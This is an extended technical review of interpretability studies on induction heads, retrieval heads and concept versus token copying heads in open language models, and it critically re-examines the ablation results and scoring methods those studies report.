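Removing random heads raised the probability at lag +1 in every model except base Gemma, and raised it ninefold in base Llama. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the removed heads normally oppose or dilute the copying of the next word. This would fit base Mistral, where the highest probability moved from the repeated word to the next one. In other models, the damage might have made list words in general more likely, so a rise in probability doesn't prove that recall of order improved. Still, general damage is a poor explanation for the losses caused by removing induction heads, because removing the same number of random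 heads had the opposite effect in all models but base Gemma.

But it is unclear how different the two groups of heads were. The study reports that most heads had similar induction scores, with an average of 0.31 in instruction-tuned Llama and 0.50 in instruction-tuned Mistral. Taken literally, the average Llama head put almost a third of its attention on one particular token among more than a thousand, which is surprisingly high if only a few specialised heads perform induction.

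It also leaves little difference in score between the groups. The scores of Llama's 1,024 heads had a standard deviation of 0.05. If they followed a bell curve, the top 100 heads would score above about 0.37, and the random control heads, from outside the top 300, would score below about 0.34. The controls would then be only slightly weaker induction heads. Average scores don't predict behaviour well either, since base Mistral had the highest average of the eight models, 0.54, but the lowest probability at lag +1.

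Another problem is that some figures for the largest removals repeat, and the study doesn't explain why. In the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, removing 150 random heads gave exactly the same probabilities, to five decimal places, as removing 250, and removing 200 gave the same as removing 300. For instruction-tuned Gemma, the probability was 0.01436 with 100, 200 and 250 random heads removed, and 0.01408 with 150 and 300. Some low values also recur for induction heads, where the effect may have reached a floor, but a floor can't explain values that alternate. Until the repetitions are explained, the results above 100 heads are weak evidence about how the effect grows with the number of heads removed.

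Bajaj and colleagues also removed induction heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers. Either restriction did less damage than removing the same number of heads from the whole model, so they conclude that the heads responsible are spread through the depth of the network. This follows if the scores rank the heads well, because if all the important heads were in one half, limiting the removal to that half would have made no difference. But the restriction also means removing some heads with lower scores, so we can't tell from this result how much each half contributes.

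### Reciting lists of letters

The last test in the April 2026 study is closer to deliberate recall. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 different letters. The first nine were shown with their reproductions as examples, and the model had to reproduce the tenth. Llama and Qwen could do this, but Mistral and Gemma did not learn it reliably. The measure is again recall at lag +1, which is how often the model followed a recalled letter with the next letter in the list.

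The intact instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.98. With 50 induction heads removed, it scored 0.28, compared with 0.90 for 50 random heads. The other three models had these scores:

| Heads removed | Qwen, instruction-tuned: induction | random | Llama, base: induction | random | Qwen, base: induction | random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
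| 25 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

In instruction-tuned Qwen, removing 50 induction heads hurt recall more than removing 50 random heads, by the largest possible margin. At 100 heads the result reversed, with no recall left after removing random heads and 0.25 left after removing induction heads. In base Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. So induction heads matter more than other heads over part of the range, but some of the random heads are necessary too, or at least the model can't do the task after losing 100 of them. These might include previous-token heads.

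The 0.25 itself means little because it apparently comes from only four of the 50 prompts. Its standard deviation is 0.50, and numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.25 can have a standard deviation that large only if there are exactly four of them. Presumably the damaged model recalled too few letters on the other prompts for the measure to apply.

Instruction-tuned Qwen also gave very different results on the two tests. With ten induction heads removed, it still scored 1.00 on the letter lists, but the probability at lag +1 in the 501-token test was only 0.14%, compared with 0.42% with one head removed. The model still scored 0.91 on the letter lists with 25 heads removed, while the lag +1 probability fell to 0.014% with 30 removed. A weakened circuit may be enough for the letter lists because that test, unlike the 501-token one, includes worked examples that show the model exactly what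 to do.

The models might also reproduce the letters partly by attending a fixed distance back. Every list has the same length, so the right letter is always the same distance back, and a head could copy the whole list without matching any letters. A head that matches only the current letter would find many misleading occurrences. Each list uses 14 of 25 letters, so a given letter appears in about five of the nine earlier lists, and twice each time because each list is reproduced. That makes about ten occurrences besides the one in the tenth list. Lists of varying length would show how much the models rely on fixed distance.

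### Detecting a pattern

In July 2025, Doan and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could recognise simple patterns without its induction heads. The model saw ten examples labelled "Foo" or "Bar" and had to infer what the labels meant in order to label a new sequence. One task was to distinguish sequences with a repetition, such as "X H X H", from those without, such as "Z E W F". Other tasks used patterns such as "V D D D" and "X B V B X", or pairs of words such as a fruit followed by an animal.

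Removing induction heads lowered the share of patterns that the model recognised by 75 to 77 percentage points on the letter tasks and by 53 to 63 points on the word tasks. It is unclear how few heads must be removed to cause this drop. Doan and colleagues write that removing three or more is enough, but their table lists essentially the same figures for removing 3% of the heads, which is 31 of 1,024. Their conclusion also refers to 3%, so 31 is probably the right number.

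The researchers interpret this as a near-total loss of the ability to detect patterns. But part of the change was a shift towards the other label, since the model became better at labelling sequences that had no pattern. Half of the sequences in each task contained a pattern, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the two changes. For the repetition task this is

$$\frac{-76.7 + 14.5}{2} = -31.1 \text{ points}$$

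Accuracy fell by 19 to 31 points across the five tasks. That is still a large effect, and removing random heads together with random neurons hardly affected pattern recognition. The researchers also noticed that the damaged model sometimes produced broken output, so some missed patterns may not reflect a failure to match letters.

The selection of heads is also slightly uncertain, because Doan and colleagues describe their score both as attention to the token that should come next and as attention to the previous copy of the current token. Only the first measure would identify induction heads.

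The model also needed certain MLP neurons. Doan and colleagues removed 250 neurons from the MLPs in the last fifth of the layers, choosing those whose activity rose most when the model began to repeat itself in generated text. This lowered recognition of patterns by 38 to 68 points, and removing the induction heads as well lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. The researchers propose that induction heads detect the repetition and then activate these neurons. The combined loss is compatible with that explanation, but also with the heads and neurons contributing separately to the answer. Recording the neurons' activity before and after removing the heads would help to decide between the two explanations.

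## Which heads fetch a passage from a long context?

An induction head looks up what followed the current word the last time that word appeared, so it needs a repeated word as a cue. A question about a long report usually gives no such cue, and the model has to find the right passage from the meaning of the question before it can copy words out of it. A few percent of a model's heads seem to do most of this copying, and masking (switching off) about 50 of them does severe damage. But different search methods produce quite different lists of these heads.

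### Needles and the retrieval score

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the answer to a question is in one short sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. In Michalak and Abreu's test, for example, the needle is about a sandwich in Dolores Park.

The answer alone doesn't reveal which heads found the needle. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, therefore recorded where each head attended while the model wrote its answer. A head gets credit for a token if the model is writing a token from the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score is

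$$\text{score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Take an invented needle, "Mary hid the spare key under a loose kitchen tile". Suppose that each of its ten words is one token and that the model recites the sentence exactly. Three of the ten steps might look like this for one head:

| Word the model writes | The head's largest weights | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| spare | 0.70 on "spare" | Yes |
| key | 0.04 on "key", less on every other token | Yes |
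| under | 0.50 on "key", 0.45 on "under" | No |

If the head also gets credit for the other seven words, its score is 9/10, or 0.9. Only the largest weight counts, so the head gets as much credit for a weight of 0.04 as for 0.70, and none for putting nearly half its attention on "under".

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, using three needles, each with its own question and haystack, at 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions in the text. They averaged each head's score over these tests and called it a retrieval head if the average was above 0.1. In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, 45 to 73% of the heads scored zero, and about 3 to 6% passed the threshold. The threshold is lenient, since a head passes if it copies just over one token in ten.

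### From incomplete answers to invented ones

The researchers then masked the highest-scoring heads and gave the models new needle tests. With 50 heads masked (about 5% of those in Llama-2-7B), every model scored below 50. Masking 50 random heads from outside this group lowered scores far less.

The answers got worse as more heads were masked. With only the strongest heads masked, the answers became incomplete. For example, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. With more heads masked, the models increasingly invented fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Even without masking, the models sometimes copied from the wrong part of the text, when the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place. When a model invented an answer, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which heads often attend to when nothing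 else matches.

The heads differ in which tokens they copy. Some were active on the whole needle sentence and others only on a phrase such as "in Dolores Park", which would explain why losing a few heads removes part of the answer. Wu and colleagues compare each head to the holder of a small piece of the needle, but I'd put it differently because the words are in the input and its stored keys and values.

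Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on tasks other than finding needles. On questions about news articles too recent for the model to know, it lowered the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. It also lowered scores on problems where the model wrote out its reasoning, but scores hardly changed when the model gave only an answer, presumably from its weights. So the heads matter for using the input in general, including recalling it verbatim.

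### Are these just induction heads?

The induction score depends only on where a head attends, while the retrieval score also depends on what the model writes and counts only copying from the needle. Wu and colleagues describe induction heads as searching for repeated patterns and retrieval heads as redirecting information according to the context. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) draws a similar distinction and adds that the two groups of heads are not necessarily the same.

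However, the definitions of induction heads and retrieval heads overlap. When the model has just written "spare", an induction head finds the earlier "spare" and attends to "key", the word after it. If the model writes "key" next, this counts toward the head's retrieval score. An ideal induction head would score 0.9, missing only "Mary", because no word comes before it in the answer. When the model recites a long needle word for word, very little of the score therefore reflects finding the passage, since most of it reflects continuing a passage already found.

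Neither study reports how many heads belong to both groups, so some of the heads masked as "retrieval heads" may also be induction heads. Computing both scores for every head in the same model would be an easy way to check.

### Different heads for different tokens

In their original paper, Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads as universal and intrinsic. The evidence for "intrinsic" is good, because the scores of a base model's heads correlated above 0.8 with those of versions trained further on long texts or on chat. "Universal" means only that every model they tested had such heads. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which is to be expected because the numbering of heads in separately trained models is arbitrary.

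Some retrieval heads are active only in certain contexts. In long-context versions of Llama-2-7B and Yi-6B, only 12 and 36 retrieval heads, respectively, copied at least one token in every context tested.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, hid a random identifier in the text and recorded which heads copied at each token. They compared sets of heads using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each token, and the sets for consecutive tokens had an index of 0.28. If both sets have 13 heads, they share only about six.

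The researchers also compared the active heads with a fixed list of the heads that copied most often overall. For Llama-3.1-8B, the index was 0.35 with the top 20 heads and 0.12 with the top 100. They take this drop as confirmation that most of the active heads are outside even a broad fixed list.

I think their figures show the opposite. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 100, the index is 13/100, or 0.13, so the observed 0.1236 is close to the maximum. A lower bound follows from the definition. The two sets together contain at least 100 heads, so their overlap must be at least $100 \times 0.1236$, or about 12.4 of the 13. The same calculation for all five models gives the last column of this table:

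| Model | Heads active at an average step | Heads active at least once | Active heads on the top-100 list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | at least 98% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | at least 98% |

Assuming that the published averages cover the same steps, a fairly stable pool of 100 heads does nearly all the copying at any moment, although many other heads copy a token once in a while. The active heads in this pool change from token to token, and a list of 20 heads is too short to cover the whole pool.

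Lin and colleagues also masked the active heads. At each step, they ran the model normally, noted which heads copied, and generated the token again without those heads. This did much more damage to Llama-3.1-8B than masking the same number of heads from the top of the fixed list. As the number of masked heads rose to 20, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though other heads from the fixed top 20 began to copy. The researchers conclude that the active heads are irreplaceable.

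The comparison favours the active heads by design, since the experimenters chose them for attending to the right token at that step, while a fixed list always includes some idle heads. Twenty is also more than the average number of active heads, so removing that many usually removed every head that was copying. A single wrong character in the identifier counts as a complete failure, so a model with zero accuracy may still have recalled part of it.

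A fixed list is still useful in practice. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of a text Llama-3.1-8B could attend to while answering questions. Choosing the heads again at each step, instead of using a fixed list, raised the F1 score from 0.51 to 0.56, but in Llama-3.2-3B it lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.50.

### Position encoding and differences between families

To fetch a word from thousands of tokens back, a head has to match its query to a distant key. Most current open models encode position by rotating queries and keys, a method called RoPE (rotary position embedding). It treats the $d$ dimensions of a query or key as pairs, and at position $m$ it rotates pair $i$ by the angle

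$$m\,\theta^{-2i/d}$$

The match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between them. A larger base $\theta$ makes most pairs of dimensions rotate more slowly, and developers often raise it so a model can handle longer texts.

Bayram tested whether a larger RoPE base prevents retrieval heads from forming, using a simpler detector than the retrieval score. It counts how often a head, at the position of the answer, attends most strongly to a token in the needle. Bayram found 42 retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B (base 10,000), 47 in Llama-3.1-8B and 87 in OLMo-2-7B (both 500,000), and 59 in Qwen2.5-7B (1,000,000). The models differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled test of the base. Retrieval heads made up 4 to 9% of the heads in these models, which extends the finding that every model has a small share of them.

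Model families differ in how much they depend on the heads that the detector finds. The needle contained a random five-character code, which all the models in the masking test recalled perfectly before any heads were masked. Masking the 87 detected heads in OLMo-2 lowered recall to zero, while masking 58 in Qwen2.5 lowered it only to 58%. Masking random heads made no difference in either model. Bayram, who worked alone, notes that nobody else has reproduced the results.

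The heads identified also depend on the detector. Bayram's second detector measures attention to the needle from the tokens of the answer. The lists of heads from the first and second detectors had a Jaccard index of 0.47 in OLMo-2 and 0.22 in Qwen2.5. If the lists are of equal length, they share about 64% and 36% of their heads, respectively. One possible reason is that finding the needle and continuing to copy from it use partly different heads.

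Bayram then zeroed parts of the queries in OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads. Zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 dimensions lowered recall to 18%, but zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. The effect went in the same direction in all five models Bayram tested this way. Bayram's explanation is that the slow dimensions encode long-range position.

A better explanation may be that these 16 pairs of dimensions let a head match content at almost any distance, because they barely encode position. With OLMo-2's base, even the fastest pair needs about 118,000 tokens for a full turn, so it turns by less than 4% of a circle over the 4,096 tokens of the texts.

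The number of retrieval heads can also change during training. In 45 saved versions of OLMo-2, it stayed at around 100 for the first 2 trillion training tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449. The finished model had only 87 in the main analysis, so either the last stage of training removed most of them or the two counts aren't comparable. The stability that Wu and colleagues found between base models and their later versions doesn't imply that the set was stable throughout the original training.

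### Masking as a training signal

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, generated two answers to each prompt, one with the normal model and one with its retrieval heads masked, then trained the normal model to prefer the first. If the masked heads are responsible for retrieval, training on the contrast between the two answers should improve the model's retrieval.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B on HELMET, a collection of long-context tests, support this in part. The table gives the scores for inputs of 128,000 tokens:

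| Heads masked to produce the worse answers | Average over all tasks | Synthetic recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 46.40 | 95.13 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 95.44 |
| The same number of other heads | 47.19 | 96.69 |
| The same number of random heads | 47.04 | 96.38 |

Masking retrieval heads raised the average score by 2.28 points, but masking other heads raised it by 0.79, so only about 1.5 points are due to the choice of heads. Summarisation improved most, by 5.6 points, but it improved by 6.8 with other heads masked. Masking retrieval heads had the largest advantage in passage ranking, where it raised the score from 13.73 to 18.16, while masking other heads lowered it to 11.38. On synthetic recall, the task closest to a needle test, masking other heads worked slightly better. Scores on that task had little room to improve, so this isn't strong evidence against the method, but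 the experiment also doesn't support a special role for retrieval heads in exact copying.

The gains were smaller in Qwen3-8B, where masking random heads worked slightly better at 128,000 tokens. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to retrieval scores, which show that retrieval ability is concentrated in a small group of heads in Llama but spread over more heads in Qwen, so Qwen's remaining heads can make up for some of the loss. This fits Bayram's result that Qwen2.5 kept more than half its recall without its retrieval heads, although four models are too few to establish the pattern.

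Training also raised retrieval scores in Llama by an average of 0.051 for the heads that the researchers had masked and 0.001 for the others. The same heads therefore kept their role and became stronger. These results are consistent with a stable group of retrieval heads, but models differ in how much their retrieval depends on that group.

### Attention to the right passage may not be enough

All the scores so far depend on where a head attends, so they can be misleading. A head may attend to the right passage too weakly to affect the answer, or it may copy something from there that doesn't help.

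*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used query-focused retrieval heads, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. The selection method uses realistic questions and picks the heads that attend most from the question to the relevant text, so the attended token doesn't have to match the next word of the answer. In the test, Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but the attention it received fell sharply.

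Softmax explains how this can happen. Suppose the right token has a score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. The right token's weight is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 4000} \approx 43\%$$

among 4,000 other tokens, but only about 9% among 32,000. It comes first both times, so the retrieval score would give the head full credit both times.

Ye and colleagues then used the heads' attention to pick out relevant tokens and made every head in the model attend more to them. This improved results on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms. The heads had evidently been finding useful passages that the rest of the model underused.

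### Scoring what a head writes

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) examines the second problem. Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is who has been to Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write something into the residual stream that raises the logit of "Yuki". This does not increase the head's retrieval score, because the attended token isn't the one the model outputs. On questions of this kind, the top head's retrieval score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on ordinary needles.

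Their method, LOCOS, calculates how much a head adds to the logit of the correct token $y$ from each earlier position $j$:

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O) \cdot u_y$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j W_O$ is the head's output if it attended only to position $j$, and $u_y$ is the vector that turns the residual stream into the logit of $y$. In the paper's illustration, a head with a weight of 0.30 on the landmark adds almost nothing to the logit, while a head with a weight of 0.08 adds 1.3.

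The score then compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$, it is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

averaged over the correct answer tokens. In another invented example from the paper, a needle of 12 tokens in a context of 3,000 contributes 4.7, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the second figure is 0.23, so the contrast is about 4.5. The score therefore rewards a head for adding much more per token from the needle than from elsewhere, even if most of its total contribution comes from elsewhere.

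Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a benchmark of needles that share few words with the questions. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. Ablating 50 heads had these effects, depending on how the researchers chose them:

| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---:|
| Retrieval score on ordinary needles | 0.292 |
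| Attention to the needle compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

The attention-based comparison in the middle row uses the same contrast as LOCOS but leaves out what the heads write. It accounts for about half of the improvement over the retrieval score, so much of LOCOS's advantage in this model comes from a better way of measuring attention. In three of the six models, removing the heads LOCOS selected did more damage than removing those the attention-only version selected. The two methods were about equal in two others, and in Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version did better with 20 or 50 heads removed.

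The paper calls its method mean ablation, but the method is gentler than that name suggests. It replaces a head's query with an average query, which leaves the head with roughly uniform attention instead of a constant output. The collapse is more striking given such a mild change. It was also fairly specific, since recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed close to normal.

### What LOCOS shows about exact copying

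The researchers chose the heads on NoLiMa and then ablated the same heads on ordinary needle tests. Performance fell in five of the six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa, so the groups include heads that matter for literal copying. This doesn't show that LOCOS is better than the retrieval score at finding those heads, because the researchers compared the two methods on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues prove that both scores rank heads the same way on literal needles under idealised conditions, where a head writes exactly the token it attends to, different tokens have unrelated output vectors, and almost all the attention is on one token.

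The distinction between literal and non-literal retrieval is also less sharp than it sounds. In the Yuki example, the difficult part is recognising that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The last step could still be copying, because the answer is a word in the needle.

LOCOS also counts only direct contributions to the logit, so a previous-token head could be essential to recalling a list and still get a low score. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching, which includes effects through later layers, only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in LOCOS's top ten.

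This may explain why the methods pick out heads at different depths of the same model. In Qwen3-8B (36 layers), the query-focused heads are in layers 17 to 20, while the top LOCOS heads are in layers 29 to 34. He et al. also found that this model needs two groups of layers to copy a name, one just past the middle and one near the end. Perhaps the middle heads find the passage and the late heads write the answer. A direct test would be to mask each group separately on the same needles and check whether the late heads still attend to the right passage without the middle ones.

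## Do different heads copy exact words and carry meaning?

In two Llama models, repeating a string of random tokens and using the meaning of the input, such as connecting the Eiffel Tower with Paris, depend on largely different heads. Removing one group of heads ruins the copying of random tokens but spares translation, and removing the other group does the reverse. In two other open models, the separation is only partial. Results with ordinary English words are harder to interpret because a model may be able to recall them either by copying or by meaning.

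### What a double dissociation rules out

Psychologists call it a double dissociation when removing set A harms task 1 but not task 2, and removing set B harms task 2 but not task 1. For example, *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) describes some patients with brain lesions who can speak but not sing, and others who can sing but not speak, which suggests that the two abilities rely on separate systems.

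A single deficit is weaker evidence because one task may be more fragile. Suppose copying nonsense needs at least 80% of a model's heads, translation needs 40%, and no head specialises in either. Losing 30% of the heads would then break copying and spare translation. But no loss could break translation and spare copying, so finding both patterns rules this explanation out.

A double dissociation doesn't rule out that both tasks depend on heads in neither set, such as previous-token heads. Performance on a task can also stay the same because the task is so easy that a damaged mechanism is still enough for it.

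The sets may also be specific to the tests used to find them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble a particular language disorder, according to a classifier. It did this separately for two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. For aphasia in GPT-2 XL, the two sets had 9 and 31 heads and shared only one head. Of the 18 sets compared, only one produced its disorder on both tasks.

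### Finding the two kinds of head

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) took their idea from research on reading. People can read a word by turning its letters into sounds or by recognising the whole word. One patient with damage to the first route read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could tell roughly what the words meant but could not use their letters to sound them out. The researchers proposed that language models also have two routes for copying, one for single tokens and one for whole words.

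To find heads that copy whole words, they used activation patching:

1. They gave the model a string of random tokens followed by a word with several tokens, such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"). After a line break came the same random tokens and the first piece of the word, "w".
2. They made a second prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy.
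3. They took one head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the first prompt, pasted it into the second, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose.

At the position where the researchers patched the head, the next token is "w". A head that copies one token at a time would help to predict "w" there, whereas a head that carries the whole word could also help with "ax" one step later. The concept copying score is the average increase over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and other terms:

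$$\text{score}_h = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \big( P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{unpatched}}(c_2) \big)$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the term. For the token copying score, the researchers replace the term with random tokens and measure the probability of the next token.

A head might raise the probability of "ax" because it copies several tokens at once, whatever they are. Feucht and colleagues checked this by also measuring the heads' effect on the second token of random strings. The largest effects for random strings were at most a third as large as those for real terms, so the heads seem to favour meaningful units.

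The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of the next word. If that word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". Models tend to store information about a whole word at its end. In three of the four models tested, heads with higher token scores tended to have lower concept scores, and in the fourth the scores were unrelated.

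However, the concept scores are very small. In Llama-2-7b, the top head raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, and the next head's score was about a tenth of that. The ranking of lower-scoring heads may therefore be noisy, so the ablations matter more than the scores.

### What happened when they removed each group

The main test is a numbered list of ten words followed by a second list. In one version, the first list is in French and the second gives the English translations, so if the tenth French word is "saumons", the model should give "salmon" as the tenth English word. In other versions, the second list gives synonyms, antonyms or capitalised forms of the words in the first. In two versions, the second list repeats the first, with one using English words and the other using nonsense such as "comes look" and "ence Camer".

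Feucht and colleagues scored only the first token of the answer and left out pairs of words that began with the same token, so a model couldn't translate by copying. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and replaced the top-ranked heads' outputs at every position with their averages over 1,024 ordinary documents.

| Model | Training tokens | After removing concept heads | After removing token heads |
|---|---:|---|---|
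| Llama-2-7b | 2 trillion | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer, copying doesn't | Nonsense copying fails, the other tasks survive |
| Llama-3-8b | Over 15 trillion | Similar to Llama-2-7b | Similar, though capitalisation seems to use both groups |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | Nonsense copying suffers too | Similar to Llama-2-7b |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer most | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer too |

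Only the Llama models show a clear double dissociation. Removing concept heads also impairs nonsense copying in OLMo-2, and removing token heads also impairs translation in Pythia. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the model may have had too little training for the two functions to separate fully. Too little training can't be the full explanation, because OLMo-2 was trained on twice as much text as Llama-2 and its functions separated less cleanly. OLMo-2 and Pythia also have more heads that rank near the top on both scores, so the two ablations partly remove the same heads in these models.

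Concept heads are mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that semantic and syntactic deficits appear at shallower depths than deficits in phonology and fluency, so the depth of the damage may itself affect the kind of error. Removing other heads from the same layers would test this.

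### Why familiar words survive

Llama-2 still copied English words accurately after either ablation. Feucht and colleagues attribute this to the two routes, since a model that can no longer copy "child" token by token can still carry the word's meaning forward and express it in English again. Nonsense has no meaning as a unit, so copying it requires the token route.

There is good evidence that concept heads carry meaning in a form that doesn't depend on the language. The researchers took the outputs of these heads while Llama-2 was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". This worked best with about 80 heads, which is also the number at which the difference between translating and copying nonsense was clearest.

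The models' errors also fit the explanation. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2 paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, dropping the phrase "not without pleasure" and turning "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent but more compact expression. In He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B answered "George" for "Orwell" when other tokens couldn't attend to the name.

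But accurate copying of English words could also come from a single, weakened mechanism. Suppose that token heads add 17 to the logit of the item to be copied and that an ablation reduces this to 10. Without copying, an ordinary noun might have a probability of 1 in 4,096 and a fragment of nonsense 1 in a million. The probability of the right answer would then be:

| Item | Intact | After ablation |
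|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary noun | 99.98% | 84% |
| Nonsense fragment | 96% | 2% |

The noun survives without a second route because it needed less help to begin with. This objection doesn't apply to the two-way dissociation between nonsense and translation in the Llama models, but it does make the survival of English copying weak evidence on its own. Removing both groups of heads at once would be a better test, since English copying should then collapse if it had switched to the concept route.

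Copying English words also looks less robust when the model has to write the whole list. In the main test, the second list already contains nine correct words, and the model supplies only the start of the tenth. Feucht and colleagues also removed 32 token heads, showed the models a list twice, and let them continue freely. Llama-3 reproduced the words without their numbers, Llama-2 wrote sentences that used some of the words, and OLMo-2 and Pythia copied none of them. These are single examples, so they don't show how often each result occurs.

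### What this means for tests with common nouns

Armeni and colleagues' stories use ordinary nouns, so low surprisal on the repeated list doesn't prove the model retained the exact words. This matters little when comparing intact models, but it can mislead after an ablation. Suppose the list contained "sofa", and a damaged model retains only the meaning, so it gives "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 50% each. The surprisal of "sofa" is then 1 bit. If nouns in the first list average 12 bits, the repeat surprisal is about 8%, which looks like excellent recall of the exact word.

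Comparing the original order with a new one doesn't separate heads that copy exact tokens from heads that carry meaning, because concept heads also help to fetch the next word. A researcher could instead repeat each ablation with three kinds of second list: the same nouns, their synonyms in the same order, and strings of nonsense that had also appeared in the first list. If removing a head makes the model worse at predicting the nonsense but not the synonyms, the head probably helps to copy exact tokens. If only the synonyms become harder to predict, the head probably carries meaning. The probability the model gives to "couch" where "sofa" should be would also show whether it had begun to paraphrase.

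When Feucht and colleagues grouped words by their number of tokens, removing concept heads damaged the translation of single-token French words less than that of longer ones. Token heads may be able to help with meaning when a word is only one token long. Many common nouns are single tokens, so a list of them is poorly suited to distinguishing token heads from concept heads.

The same caution applies to needles that are ordinary sentences, such as the one about a sandwich in Dolores Park. The random codes that Bayram and Lin and colleagues hid in their texts test verbatim recall better because a model can't reconstruct a code from its meaning.

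### Pronouns and competing routes

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the two routes in a task where they should give different answers. In one story, a technician thought that "he" had been having a bad day, and a customer felt energetic because "she" had slept deeply. The model then has to choose the pronoun for the technician. It will choose "he" if it carries forward the technician together with his pronoun, but "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun.

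The researchers swapped the order of the two characters and patched each head's output from one version of the story into the other. They identified a head as a concept head if patching it raised the probability of the technician's pronoun, and as a token head if patching it raised the probability of the customer's. They then zeroed the outputs of the highest-ranked heads at the last position of the prompt and tested the models on 50 new examples.

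| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

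Removing concept heads lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of random heads in every model except Llama, where both caused the same small drop. Two OLMo models had an accuracy of 0.16, below the 0.33 expected from guessing among "he", "she" and "they", so these models often switched to a wrong pronoun instead of choosing at random.

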